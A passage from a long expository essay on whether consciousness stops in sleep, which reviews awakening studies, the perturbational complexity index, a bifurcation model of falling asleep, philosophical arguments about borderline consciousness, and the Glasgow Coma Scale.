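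After discarding unusable recordings, the researchers had 62 awakenings. The computer had predicted an experience 36 times and was right 33 times. It had predicted no experience 26 times and was right 21 times. Overall, 87 per cent of its predictions were correct. If sleepers reported the opposite whenever a prediction was wrong, 38 of the 62 awakenings produced an experience, so always guessing "experience" would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

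The extreme thresholds made the task easier by leaving out the intermediate cases. Judging by the undisturbed night, no more than 30 per cent of non-REM sleep could have met either condition, so the computer made no prediction for at least 70 per cent of it.

The volunteers could have been in N2 or N3 when the computer woke them, and extreme slow activity is more likely in N3. In the same laboratory's 2013 study, people woken from N3 reported no experience 77 per cent of the time. Knowing only that someone was in N3 might therefore have been almost as good a guide as the computer, whose predictions of no experience were correct about 81 per cent of the time. But sleep stage can't explain the accuracy of the computer's predictions of experience. Of these, 92 per cent were correct, whereas the 2013 volunteers reported experiences after only 42 per cent of awakenings from N2.

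Three people reported nothing although the computer had predicted an experience, but they could have had one and forgotten it. Five described an experience the computer had not predicted, which forgetting can't explain. Perhaps the experience ended before the minute the computer measured, or perhaps people can have experiences while slow waves fill the hot zone.

### Attempts to repeat the result

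Ruby lists 14 earlier studies that compared the EEG before reports of dreaming with the EEG before reports of no dreaming, and says their results were inconsistent. After 2017, studies of older adults and of people with narcolepsy partly replicated the findings of Siclari and colleagues, but other studies did not.

The strictest test came from Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020), in *The Dream Catcher experiment*. One team collected recordings and reports from nine people in Finland. It gave a second team 54 one-minute recordings of N2 and N3 sleep, half taken before reports of dreaming and half before reports of nothing, without saying which were which. A computer program sorted the recordings into two groups by the strength of their slow and fast activity, and the second team had to say which group came before reports of dreaming. They tried five times, learning a little more each time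 about which recordings belonged together, and never did significantly better than chance.

The second team could not adjust its analysis until it matched the reports, whereas Siclari and colleagues say they did not analyse their first two experiments blind. The first team had also balanced N2 and N3 between the dreamers and the non-dreamers, so depth of sleep was little help in telling them apart. But there were only 54 recordings, and the program had no labelled examples to learn from, so it might have sorted them by some large difference unrelated to dreaming. The result makes it unlikely that slow activity is an obvious sign of experience, but the team could easily have missed a modest one.

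The 2025 analysis by Wong and colleagues suggests that brain recordings contain a modest sign of whether a sleeper is having an experience. They took the last 30 seconds of recording before each report in six of their database's collections, including Siclari and colleagues' Wisconsin collection. They trained programs on some recordings and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 200 random divisions of the data. They scored the programs by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a program gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen recording with an experience than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing at random would score 0.5, and a perfect program would score 1.

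The best programs averaged 0.586 for non-REM sleep and 0.700 for REM sleep. Both did reliably better than chance, but a program that scores 0.586 picks the wrong recording of the pair about 41 per cent of the time. The non-REM program had a harder task than that of Siclari and colleagues, because it had to rate ordinary moments as well as extreme ones and had only three electrodes, one of them at the back of the head. Better recordings may give better predictions, but at present nobody could tell with much confidence from a recording of typical non-REM sleep whether the sleeper would report an experience. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, a 2025 review of awakening studies, notes that researchers still do not agree on which brain activity goes with dreaming.

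### The perturbational complexity index

All these studies measure activity that the brain produces by itself. The perturbational complexity index instead measures how the brain responds to a disturbance. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the index based on the idea that the parts of a conscious brain must influence one another and also behave differently from one another.

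A researcher holds a magnetic coil against the person's head and sends a brief pulse through the skull, which makes neurons in a small patch of cortex fire. Sixty electrodes record the activity that follows. The researcher repeats the pulse a couple of hundred times and averages the responses, so that activity unrelated to the pulse cancels out.

A computer then estimates where in the cortex the response came from during the first 300 milliseconds. It makes a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and enters a 1 wherever the pulse caused significant activity and a 0 elsewhere.

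The computer then measures how far the grid can be compressed, much as a zip program shrinks a file. The row 0101010101 is easy to compress because "01 five times" describes it completely, while 0110100011 has no such shortcut. The computer counts the new patterns it finds as it reads through the grid, then corrects for the proportion of 1s, since a grid that is nearly all 0s is always easy to compress. The result is a number between 0 and 1.

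The index can be low because the pulse affects only the patch under the coil, leaving the grid almost empty, or because it sets off the same response everywhere, making the grid full but repetitive. One volunteer scored 0.51 when awake. During non-REM sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a score of 0.21. A stronger pulse produced a large slow wave across much of the cortex, but the score was only 0.23 because most places responded in the same way.

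Casali reports these values for healthy people:

| State | People | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| REM sleep, with a dream reported | 1 | 0.46 | – |
| N1 | 1 | 0.39 | – |
| Non-REM sleep, mainly N3 | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Anaesthesia with propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Anaesthesia with xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
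| Deep sedation with midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |

Nobody in deep sleep or under full anaesthesia scored above 0.31, and nobody awake scored below 0.44. This separates the groups much more cleanly than any measure of spontaneous activity has separated people within a sleep stage, and it held for three drugs that act on the brain in different ways. But waking people differ from deep sleepers and anaesthetised people in more than consciousness, so the score may reflect one of those other differences. The table has only one REM sleeper, whose score matters a great deal because dreaming is the best example of experience in someone who is asleep and unresponsive.

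In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto (2016) then looked for a cut-off score above which a person counts as conscious. The cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious without error in 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could all say whether they had been conscious. Doctors have since used it to assess patients who can't say anything.

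### Calibrating on people who remember nothing

To set a cut-off, researchers need people they know to be unconscious, and they identify these people mainly by their reports. Darracq and colleagues, for example, concluded that volunteers under propofol had been unconscious because none recalled anything afterwards. Casarotto and colleagues had better evidence than a sleep stage, because they sorted people by their reports. But a sleeper who had an experience and forgot it would still be counted as unconscious.

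Suppose researchers measure the index in 100 people who are awake and 100 people in N3 who report nothing when woken. The awake people all score at least 0.44, and the sleepers score between 0.18 and 0.31. The researchers therefore count anyone who scores above 0.31 as conscious. The test appears to have 100 per cent sensitivity, meaning it identifies every conscious person, and 100 per cent specificity, meaning it never counts an unconscious person as conscious.

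Now suppose that 20 of the sleepers had a faint sense of existing but forgot it at once, and that they were the ones who scored between 0.26 and 0.31. The cut-off should have been about 0.25, but the researchers set it at 0.31 because they had counted those 20 as unconscious. The test therefore finds only 100 of the 120 conscious people, a sensitivity of 83 per cent, and misses all 20 with minimal experience. A new sleeper who scored 0.28 would count as unconscious, although everyone in the original group with a similar score was conscious. Measuring another thousand people wouldn't reveal the mistake, because their reports would be wrong in the same way.

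The outcome depends on how faint experience affects the index. If the 20 had scored from 0.18 to 0.31, like the truly unconscious sleepers, no cut-off could have told them apart. If they had scored 0.5, like people who are awake, they would have been above the cut-off despite being classed as unconscious. The researchers would then have calculated a specificity of 80 per cent and thought the index worse than it was. The actual data showed a clean separation, so if any of the deep sleepers had experiences, those experiences did not raise the index to waking levels.

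Some of the sleepers probably did have experiences, although Casali describes non-REM sleep as a condition in which consciousness is "unambiguously lost". Only six people provided the sleep scores. If each had a 77 per cent chance of having no experience, the figure Darracq and colleagues give for N3, the chance that all six had none is about 21 per cent. With the figure of 41 per cent from the database of Wong and colleagues, it is about half a per cent. The 77 per cent figure may be closer, because the researchers did some of this testing early in the night, when experiences are less common. But each measurement takes several minutes, which gives a sleeper time to have an experience. So at least one sleeper probably had an experience during part of the measurement and still scored no more than 0.28, either because averaging hid the experience or because the index misses some experiences.

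Nieminen and colleagues tested how the brain responds to magnetic pulses during non-REM sleep. They woke six people repeatedly after a series of pulses and obtained 187 usable answers, of which 58 per cent described an experience or a white dream. The pulses had produced a larger slow wave when people reported nothing. Part of the response stayed in step with the pulse for longer when they reported an experience, typically 190 milliseconds against 159. Recordings from two minutes earlier showed no such difference, which suggests that it reflected the sleeper's momentary state and not a lasting difference between good and poor dream reporters.

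This is good evidence that the response varies with sleepers' reports within one kind of sleep, but it comes from very few people. For one volunteer, the researchers used only the later nights, after they had strengthened the pulse because his earlier responses hadn't followed the others' pattern. They also measured the size and timing of the response, not the index itself. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* that researchers have usually tested complexity measures by comparing waking with states that look unconscious, and have seldom compared people with and without experiences in the same state.

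*EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* applied the same kind of compression to the sleeping brain's spontaneous activity and reports that complexity differed between stages. But in 99 awakenings from N2 sleep, complexity at the back of the head was no higher before reports of dreams than before reports of nothing. A measure can therefore distinguish sleep stages without showing whether the sleeper is having an experience.

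### What the theories predict

If researchers had a well-supported theory of consciousness, they could use it to interpret a low score instead of relying on reports. The leading theories all imply that people in the deepest N3 sleep have little or no experience, but they differ on cases where only part of the brain is active or a sleeper reports awareness without content.

Ping, Guan and colleagues (2025) summarise two theories of consciousness in *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*. Tononi's integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. Global workspace theory, which developed from Baars's work, ties it to broadcasting information across the cortex.

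On Tononi's theory, consciousness depends on how neurons can affect each other, even if few of them are firing. N3 makes experience less likely because neurons that receive a signal soon fall silent and can't pass on a varied response. But an active patch at the back of the cortex could support a dream while the front was full of slow waves. On the theory, even a nearly quiet cortex could support an experience without content, as long as its neurons would respond normally to a signal. A person in that state should have a high perturbational complexity index, although little was happening in their brain before the pulse.

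A global workspace theorist would expect no experience in N3 because slow waves, which are strongest towards the front of the brain, prevent broadcasting. Activity confined to the hot zone wouldn't be enough to produce experience. Completely empty awareness is hard to fit into this theory, since there would be nothing to broadcast. A sense of being alive is easier to fit, because the brain could broadcast information about the body or the passing of time.

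Higher-order theories, of which Rosenthal's is the best known, hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it, for instance by having a thought about it. On this view, an experience that a person is unaware of having is a contradiction, so a deep sleeper who was unaware of her own mental states would have no experience, however active her visual cortex was. She could have a sense of presence if she had a thought such as "I exist".

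These theories give different answers because each treats a different feature of waking experience as essential. In an alert person, rich interaction between parts of the brain, information available for many uses, and awareness of one's own state all occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. A sleeper with an active hot zone and a quiet frontal cortex might have only the rich interaction. Sleep is therefore a good place to test the theories, but for the same reason researchers can't use any one of them to calibrate a measure of consciousness in N3 without assuming what they want to find out.

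### How thermometers became trustworthy

A defender of brain measures can say that physicists once had the same problem with thermometers and solved it. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different pressures. He trusted the air thermometers, without needing to know the true temperature in advance, because their readings didn't depend on details that shouldn't matter.

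Consciousness researchers could do the same. If several signs with different physical bases agreed about which sleepers were conscious, the simplest explanation would be that they were all tracking experience. Some signs do agree. Siclari and colleagues note that many studies of waking people, comparing brain activity when they saw a picture with activity when they missed it, also point to the hot zone. Bréchet and Michel (2022), in *EEG Microstates in Altered States of Consciousness*, describe a different analysis, which divides the EEG into patterns that each last about a tenth of a second. In non-REM sleep, one pattern associated with the back of the cortex was less common when people were dreaming, and they interpret this as a local awakening in that region.

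Agreement between brain signs of consciousness is weaker evidence when the signs share a source of error. Researchers chose the sleep signs because they matched people's reports, so if sleepers regularly forget faint experiences, all these signs will tend to class faint experience as unconsciousness. Evidence from waking people is more independent, because they can say straight away whether they saw a picture. Suppose researchers derived two signs entirely from waking people and applied them to 100 sleepers who reported no experience. If each sign classed 20 sleepers as conscious at random, the two groups would overlap by about four people. If they overlapped by 15, forgotten experience would become a serious explanation, though researchers would still have to rule out others, such as lighter sleep.

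In N3, a sign of consciousness that works for seeing pictures or for vivid dreams may not work for a bare sense of existing. Thermometers once posed a similar problem. Mercury shrinks sharply when it freezes at about −39 °C, and some eighteenth-century observers in Siberia, not realising that theirs had frozen, recorded temperatures far lower than any that occur there. Physicists measured great cold properly by using substances such as alcohol, which stayed liquid and could be compared with mercury at temperatures where both worked. Sleep researchers might make a similar comparison in N2, where some people report a sense of presence and nothing else. If a sign reliably separated those awakenings from ones where people denied even that, researchers would have some reason to trust it in N3.

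## Is there a moment at which consciousness stops?

Nobody remembers the instant of falling asleep, so people can't tell from memory whether their experience stopped suddenly or faded out. The best evidence of a sudden change comes from *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* (Li, Ilina and colleagues, 2025), a study that tracked the brain activity of more than a thousand people as they fell asleep. Nir Grossman, who led the study, concluded that falling asleep is "a bifurcation, not a gradual process" (Yglesias, *Falling asleep follows a brain "tipping point", Imperial-led study shows*). But his claim is about when the brain falls asleep, and experience may not stop at the same time.

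### The distance to sleep

The recordings came from 1,011 people, aged 69 on average, who slept at home and took 3 to 90 minutes to fall asleep. Every three seconds, a computer calculated 50 properties of the latest six seconds of EEG, such as the strength of its slow waves and how hard it was to compress. These 50 numbers locate a point in a 50-dimensional space, as latitude, longitude and altitude locate an aeroplane, and the point moves as the person falls asleep.

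Li and colleagues defined sleep onset as the start of the first unbroken minute of N2. As the destination, they took the median value of each property over the next ten minutes. They called the straight-line distance from the current point to the destination the "sleep distance". If the current values are x₁ to x₅₀ and the destination is o₁ to o₅₀, the distance is

s = √[(x₁ − o₁)² + (x₂ − o₂)² + … + (x₅₀ − o₅₀)²].

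They measured each property in standard deviations, so that properties with large numerical values wouldn't dominate the total.

Averaged across people, the distance stayed fairly steady until about ten minutes before sleep onset and then fell steeply. The researchers found no drop when they treated the halfway point of the wait as sleep onset, so the drop isn't just a result of measuring from the end point.

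*Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* proposes that the brain goes through a fold bifurcation, in which gradually increasing pressure makes a stable state disappear. Its supplement gives the example of bending a stick, which hardly changes shape until the force reaches a certain level and it snaps. A fold bifurcation equation accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the average curve and put the tipping point 4.5 minutes before sleep onset.

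A system close to a tipping point should also recover more slowly from small disturbances, just as a ball takes longer to roll back to the middle of a shallower bowl. Each reading then resembles the one before it more closely, and the swings get larger. Li and colleagues found both changes in the minutes before people fell asleep, and neither during periods when people weren't falling asleep.

They repeated the analysis on 36 younger adults who spent a total of 267 nights in a laboratory. They used one night's recording to locate each person's sleep onset, then tracked the distance to it on the other nights. The tracked curves matched the actual ones with an accuracy of about 0.95, but this is a cosine similarity, a lenient measure for curves that never fall below zero. If the distance were 6 for 27 minutes and 3 for the last three, a flat line that missed the drop would still score 0.99.

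Finding the tipping point is a better test. On average, the computer's estimates came 0.82 minutes after the tipping point that the researchers later calculated from the whole curve, but early and late errors partly cancel in that average. The errors had a standard deviation of 2.14 minutes, so if they followed a bell curve, the typical estimate was off by nearly two minutes. That is still quite good, given that the people took 42 minutes on average to fall asleep.

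The evidence for a bifurcation is weaker than the evidence for a rapid change. Li and colleagues didn't test their equation against rival models, so a steep but ordinary slope might fit the curves just as well. Single nights were also messier than the average, and among the 603 older people who stayed properly asleep after sleep onset, the equation accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in a typical person's curve. Even the steep part lasts for minutes. The computer takes about 90 readings between the average tipping point and sleep onset, many intermediate between waking and sleep.

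### Experience after the tipping point

Most people probably pass the tipping point while they are still having experiences. By the standard criteria, 94 per cent of the older group were still awake at the group's average tipping point. In the younger group, the tipping point came during waking on 31 per cent of nights and during N1 on nearly all the rest. In a 2013 serial awakening study, Siclari and colleagues found that people described an experience 96 per cent of the time when questioned awake and 77 per cent of the time when questioned in N1.

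In *EEG Microstate Dynamics Associated with Dream-Like Experiences During the Transition to Sleep* (2022), Diezig, Denzer and colleagues had 45 young adults lie in a reclining chair in the early evening with their eyes closed, and questioned each of them 5 to 12 times as they drifted off. In 297 of the 348 questionings, participants described an experience, and in 29 they reported one they couldn't recall. They reported no experience in only 15, although the researchers had told them that having nothing to report was fine.

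The participants also rated how sleepy they were, how much control they had over their thoughts, and how aware they were of being in the laboratory. The sleepier they felt, the less control and awareness they reported, with correlations of 0.52 for control and 0.60 for awareness. Diezig and colleagues conclude that people lose this kind of reflective awareness before they lose experience. Few recordings reached N2, so the results don't show what happens later.

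People's experiences at sleep onset can be odd. The review *Differentiating Oneiric Stupor in Agrypnia Excitata From Dreaming Disorders* lists geometric patterns, flashes of light, faces, animals, ringing phones and feelings of floating or falling. In *Intrusions of a drowsy mind*, Noreika, Canales-Johnson and colleagues (2015) studied one person whose inner speech suddenly changed course in unpredictable ways during drowsiness.

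But strangeness doesn't mark the boundary of sleep either. Paris Brain Institute's *Dreaming while awake* (2026) describes a study of 92 practised nappers. Researchers interrupted them with an alarm or had them hold a bottle that fell when they dozed off. The nappers then described the previous ten seconds and rated the experience for bizarreness, among other things. A computer sorted the answers into four groups: fleeting memories, awareness of the surroundings, bizarre images, and deliberate thought. All four occurred in waking, at sleep onset and in light sleep. While awake, one woman saw ants crawling over her against a background of crossword puzzles, and a man who was fully asleep went through his plans for the next day.

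The way the brain works may therefore change suddenly at the tipping point without an equally sudden change in experience. Researchers could test this by using Li and colleagues' method to interrupt people at set times, such as two minutes before the tipping point, at the tipping point, and two, four and eight minutes after it. If reports of experience fell sharply at one of these times on most nights, that would be evidence of a switch. If they fell slowly, experience might be fading gradually or stopping suddenly at a different time each night, and averages alone couldn't distinguish between the two.

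### Abilities that stop at different times

Falling asleep feels like a single event partly because people usually lose several abilities within a few minutes of each other. They stop following what is happening in the room, acting deliberately and storing memories, and perhaps they stop having experiences. But some of these often stop while others continue, so it is less reasonable to talk about one switch.

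Even the cortex doesn't fall asleep all at once. When Li and colleagues analysed its regions separately, the back of the brain reached its tipping point about 2.3 minutes before sleep onset on average, and the front about 1.4 minutes before. Earlier studies of slow waves had suggested that the front falls asleep first, so the order may depend on what researchers measure.

In local sleep, some parts of the brain show sleep activity while others show waking activity. In 2011 Vladyslav Vyazovskiy and colleagues reported that in rats kept awake for hours, small groups of neurons in the cortex briefly fell silent, as they do in deep sleep, while the rats were active with their eyes open. When this happened in the motor cortex just before a rat reached for a sugar pellet, the rat was more likely to miss. *Does the Mind Wander When the Brain Takes a Break?*, a review, suggests that local slow waves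 could act as a kind of switch for particular experiences. If so, a sleeper might lose the experience of moving while still seeing a dream landscape, because different groups of neurons fell silent at different times.

*Awake or Sleeping?* explains that features of waking and of different sleep stages can occur at the same time, and sleepwalking is an extreme example. In *Sleepy Brains, Dreamy Minds*, researchers questioned sleepwalkers about their episodes and recorded their brain activity. The sleepwalkers varied widely, both between people and between episodes, in how conscious they were, how cut off they were from their surroundings, and how much they forgot. Activity towards the back of the brain went with dream-like experience, whereas activity in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for forming memories, predicted memory. A sleepwalker who recalls nothing may therefore have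 had a dream-like experience without forming a memory of it.

*Sleepy Brains, Dreamy Minds* describes this variation as a continuum, but that doesn't mean consciousness was indefinite in any one episode. The ages at which people marry also form a continuum, yet each person is either married or not at any given time.

People can still respond to the outside world after falling asleep. In a 2023 study, Başak Türker and her colleagues in Paris played real and made-up words to 49 people during naps, 27 of whom had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. They had asked the nappers to smile at one kind of word and frown at the other, and recorded tiny contractions of the facial muscles. Both groups responded correctly in most stages of sleep, except that those without narcolepsy did not in N3. Responses were more common when the EEG just before the word suggested richer mental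 activity, so sleepers seem to have brief periods when they can respond to the outside world.

A correct frown in response to a word doesn't prove that the sleeper experienced it. DB, the patient who guessed letters he said he couldn't see, gave correct answers without apparent experience. But a sleeper who can tell real words from invented ones hasn't lost contact with the world in one step. Li and colleagues mention another study in which people squeezed a ball each time they breathed in as they fell asleep, and differed greatly in how they stopped.

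Consciousness may also have gaps while people are awake. In Siclari and colleagues' 2013 study, awake participants had no experience to describe in about 4 per cent of questionings. If that rate held throughout a 16-hour day, people would be blank for about 38 minutes of it. Anyone who takes a report of "nothing" to mean unconsciousness in sleep should explain why it doesn't mean the same in waking. Delphine Oudiette, who helped lead the Paris napping study, says that parts of the brain may be asleep when a waking person's mind goes blank. But the person may instead have been staring at a wall and either forgotten it or not thought it worth mentioning.

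### Four options for every second

This evidence does not settle whether experience itself has to stop at an exact moment. Consciousness is borderline when it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that someone is having an experience. A hazy experience is not borderline in this sense. Someone who wakes up unsure where she is or what day it is definitely has an experience, even though its content is confused.

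Patchy experience isn't borderline either. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog post *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) described in a comment an eye operation under local anaesthetic, during which the reader heard the surgeon talking without taking in the words and the experience came and went. Schwitzgebel replied that anyone who definitely has any experience, however little, is definitely conscious, though there might have been borderline moments in between.

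In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that there are borderline cases of consciousness. He observes that the question of which animals and other things are conscious has only four possible kinds of answer: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between the things that are and the things that aren't, or some things are borderline. He rejects the first three.

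We can apply the same argument to time. Suppose a woman is reading in bed at 11.00 and is in N3 sleep at 11.40, when she would say "nothing" if woken. Either she is conscious for all of the 2,400 seconds in between, for none of them, she changes sharply from conscious to unconscious one or more times, or there are some borderline moments.

She is presumably conscious while she reads. Eliminativists, who say that consciousness doesn't exist, would deny this, but Schwitzgebel replies that they still need a word for whatever distinguishes the states that other people call conscious. They then face the same question of whether that property stops sharply.

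The view that a sleeper is conscious throughout sleep is much harder to dismiss than the view that everything in the universe is conscious, which implies that electrons are conscious and which most people find incredible. A sleeper could be conscious at every second if deep sleep always involves some faint experience, as Descartes and the Advaita philosophers believed. Schwitzgebel allows for this, since he expects moments of borderline consciousness on the way into sleep only if we assume that people sometimes definitely lack experience in dreamless sleep. The argument can't support that assumption, so it doesn't show that consciousness ever stops.

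If she does lose consciousness, either there is a sharp line where it stops or there are borderline moments. Schwitzgebel rejects a sharp line mainly because nearly every scientific theory bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees. Baldness, similarly, depends on the amount of hair, and no particular hair makes the difference. Global workspace theory, for example, gives no reason to think that broadcasting to 1,000 groups of neurons would be enough for consciousness when broadcasting to 999 would not. Higher-order theories have the same difficulty, because a brain can represent its own states more or less fully.

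Consciousness might stop suddenly even if falling asleep is gradual, just as water cools steadily and then suddenly turns to ice. Schwitzgebel answers that freezing isn't perfectly sharp either, since there are intermediate states on a small enough scale. Many other properties of water also change at about the same time as it freezes. If consciousness stopped in the same way, memory, attention, responsiveness and brain activity should change together when it did, and often they don't. If consciousness changed sharply while everything else changed slowly, it would seem to have very little effect on what the brain does.

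Li and colleagues' results, published two years later, show many properties of the EEG changing together over a few minutes, which seems to support the comparison with freezing. But the change comes too early to be the end of experience for most people, and it passes through many intermediate readings. Schwitzgebel also accepts that sudden transitions may be typical. He argues against the much stronger claim that nobody ever has a borderline moment, even for a millisecond.

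The other defence is what Schwitzgebel calls the Luminous Penny View. Having one penny is definitely different from having no money, although it makes almost no difference to what you can buy. Similarly, experience might shrink to a tiny grey dot and then vanish. The final change would be sharp but too small for researchers to notice.

Schwitzgebel objects that brains are too complicated to plausibly produce exactly the smallest possible amount of experience. A lizard's eyes take in a rich scene, so if the lizard sees anything consciously, it probably sees more than a dot. He thinks the states between waking and dreamless sleep are also too complex to produce so little experience.

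Some people woken from N2 reported a sense of being alive or of time passing, which makes this objection less convincing for sleepers. If their reports are accurate, a complicated brain can produce a very simple experience, which is close to what the Luminous Penny View requires. But that doesn't mean the step from that experience to none is sharp. A sense of being alive could itself depend on brain activity that fades by degrees, which would raise the same question as the fading of richer experience.

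### "Even a dim light is a light"

Many philosophers think borderline consciousness is impossible, whatever the brain does. On this view, consciousness is like a light that may be faint or may flicker but is either on or off at any moment. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, quotes David Papineau's statement of this intuition: "Surely a light is on, or it is not". When we try to imagine the woman at a moment between 11.00 and 11.40, we imagine either no experience at all or a dull, muddled one, which still seems to be an experience.

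Michael Antony has developed this into an argument about concepts. He says that anyone who fully grasps a vague concept can imagine a gradual series of cases, from things that clearly don't fall under it to things that clearly do. For baldness, we can imagine a row of men, each with slightly less hair than the last. He thinks we have nothing to vary in this way for consciousness. If we imagine a row of creatures with more or less of a point of view, every creature with any point of view is already conscious. If we vary their brain activity instead, we rely on a theory about how consciousness depends on the brain, and our ordinary concept is neutral between such theories.

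Jonathan Simon makes a similar argument about a woman slowly falling asleep. He says that any description of the case is compatible with a definite cut-off. Describing her thoughts as getting vaguer and her EEG as getting slower doesn't show that there was any second when it was indefinite whether she was conscious.

Michael Tye sees merit in both sides. In 1996 he gave the example of a tone that fades until the listener can't tell whether she still hears it. He later rejected the example, arguing that she is conscious throughout and ends up hearing silence. That reply is harder to apply to sleep, because a sleeper may have nothing left to hear or notice.

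In 2021 Tye argued that consciousness must be vague if it depends on the brain, since brain states are vague, but that it can't be vague, since nobody can conceive of a borderline case. He proposes that all matter has a basic property, consciousness*, which is never vague. An animal is conscious when matter with this property is arranged in the right way, and it can be indefinite whether the arrangement is right. Tye's view therefore doesn't imply that a sleeper's consciousness stops at an exact moment, because consciousness* never stops and the arrangement may be lost gradually.

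Schwitzgebel replies that the demand to imagine a borderline case of consciousness is contradictory. Imagining an experience from the inside means imagining what it is like, but in a borderline case there is nothing that it is definitely like. Anyone who succeeds has therefore imagined a case that isn't borderline. He compares this to looking for borderline bald people through a filter that shows only definitely bald ones.

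He also doubts that people understand the concept well enough to tell where its boundaries lie. People in 1500 might have thought that metals could be more or less gold, and that everything was either alive or not. They would have had it nearly backwards, since an atom is gold if it has 79 protons, whereas some things are borderline cases of life. Even so, they were talking about gold and living things. Antony himself allows that scientific discoveries might one day give people a graded concept of consciousness.

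Schwitzgebel's reply seems right about imagination, because people can't imagine borderline consciousness from the inside whether or not it exists, so their failure to do so is no evidence against it. A claim that something exists can also be vague. "There is a heap of sand on the floor" can be neither clearly true nor clearly false, because "heap" is vague, and if "experience" is vague, "there is an experience" will be too. The same applies to Nagel's formula that there is *something* it is like, which may preserve some of the light comparison's appeal because it can seem that there must be either something or nothing.

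The reply doesn't show that borderline cases are real. To show that, Schwitzgebel needs consciousness to depend on the brain in roughly the way that baldness depends on hair. As he admits, someone who is certain that experience is all or nothing can reject his conclusion and infer that the theories he relies on are wrong. That is a lot to give up for an intuition that experience is either on or off. The sleeping brain changes by degrees on every measure that researchers have, so a perfectly exact end to experience would have no counterpart in any of them.

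### When would indeterminacy matter?

An old-fashioned light bulb takes a fraction of a second to go dark, but it still switches off. Likewise, if the woman's experience were borderline for ten seconds and definitely absent for the next half-hour, it would be correct to say that she had lost consciousness, but wrong to claim to know the exact instant. Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, think that even "bald" has a precise boundary that nobody can discover. If they are right, she had an exact last moment of consciousness, but only in the way that a balding man has an exact last day of not being bald.

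It would matter more if she lost and regained experience 20 times between 11.15 and 11.40, because she would then have no single moment of losing consciousness. Each loss could still be sharp, and she could still be definitely unconscious until experience returned.

A long borderline period would be a much more serious problem. If she were borderline conscious from 11.20 until a dream began at 12.50, it would not be definitely true that her consciousness was off at any point in between. Searle and Tononi would also lose the clear case of unconsciousness that they use to explain the word "consciousness". Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't show how long borderline periods last, so they could take up a few milliseconds or most of N3.

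One of his examples suggests how a long period might arise. If a person is conscious of something only when she can report it, a picture she can report when asked some questions but not others may be a borderline case of consciousness. The N2 sleepers who answered "nothing" to an open question but "yes" to one about a sense of presence fit this description well. On a theory that doesn't tie experience to reports, they might have been definitely conscious but needed a more specific question to report it, or definitely unconscious and misled by the question about presence.

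Papineau describes a different way in which there might be no fact about when consciousness stops. He imagines people who have a word for whale oil and then start using a petroleum product that looks and works the same. There may be no answer to whether their word covers the new product, although the product isn't halfway between two things. Papineau thinks it may be similarly undecided which of several brain properties "conscious" refers to. Suppose the candidates are activity at the back of the cortex and broadcasting across the whole cortex, and the woman loses the broadcasting at 11.18 and the activity at the back at 11.31. Then "she was unconscious at 11.25" would be neither true nor false, even if each property stopped instantly.

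Schwitzgebel doubts that the meaning of "conscious" is undecided in this way, because he thinks the examples pick out one obvious property. Chin thinks scientists could deal with such cases by using evidence to guide their choice of which property the word stands for, as biologists have done with "species". That choice would put the woman's loss of consciousness at either 11.18 or 11.31. But two laboratories could choose differently without either being wrong, so whether she was conscious at 11.25 would depend partly on which one recorded her. Of all these possibilities, only a long borderline period or an undecided meaning would seriously undermine the claim that consciousness switches off, and the evidence so far rules out neither.

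## Are sleep, anaesthesia and coma degrees of the same thing?

Many doctors would say they are. Zeman defines consciousness as coming in degrees, from waking through sleep into coma, which is close to what hospital staff mean by a patient's "level of consciousness". On this view a coma is rather like a very deep sleep, and a brain measure that works for one should work for the other. A simple bedside test did much to shape this idea.

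### The coma scale

McKilliam (2020), in *What is a global state of consciousness?*, traces talk of levels to the tests that doctors use on people with brain damage. The best known is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which the neurosurgeons Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett introduced in 1974. A doctor speaks to the patient and, if that has no effect, causes some pain, for instance by pressing on a fingernail. The doctor then gives points for the best response of each kind:

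| Points | Eyes | Speech | Limbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | obeys commands |
| 5 | – | knows who and where they are | reaches towards the source of the pain |
| 4 | open without prompting | confused | pulls away from the pain |
| 3 | open when someone speaks | odd words | bends abnormally |
| 2 | open in response to pain | sounds without words | straightens abnormally |
| 1 | stay closed | none | no movement |

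The three numbers add up to between 3 and 15, and doctors usually regard a total of 8 or less as coma. McKilliam also lists the reaction of the pupils, which is part of a later extension of the scale. People who treat the total as a level of consciousness assume that a patient with a higher total is more conscious.

A man with locked-in syndrome scores 6 on the Glasgow Coma Scale if his eyes are open (4) but he can't speak (1) or move his limbs (1). A woman in a vegetative state scores 10 if her eyes are open (4), she groans (2) and she pulls her hand away when a doctor presses on a fingernail (4). Her score is higher even though he is fully conscious and she may have no experience at all.

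A healthy man in N3 sleep would score 3 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, the lowest possible score, if the doctor only watched him. But the test requires the doctor to speak to him, and when he wakes up and asks what is going on, he scores 15. The scale measures how people respond to attempts to rouse them, and isn't designed to show what they were experiencing before that.

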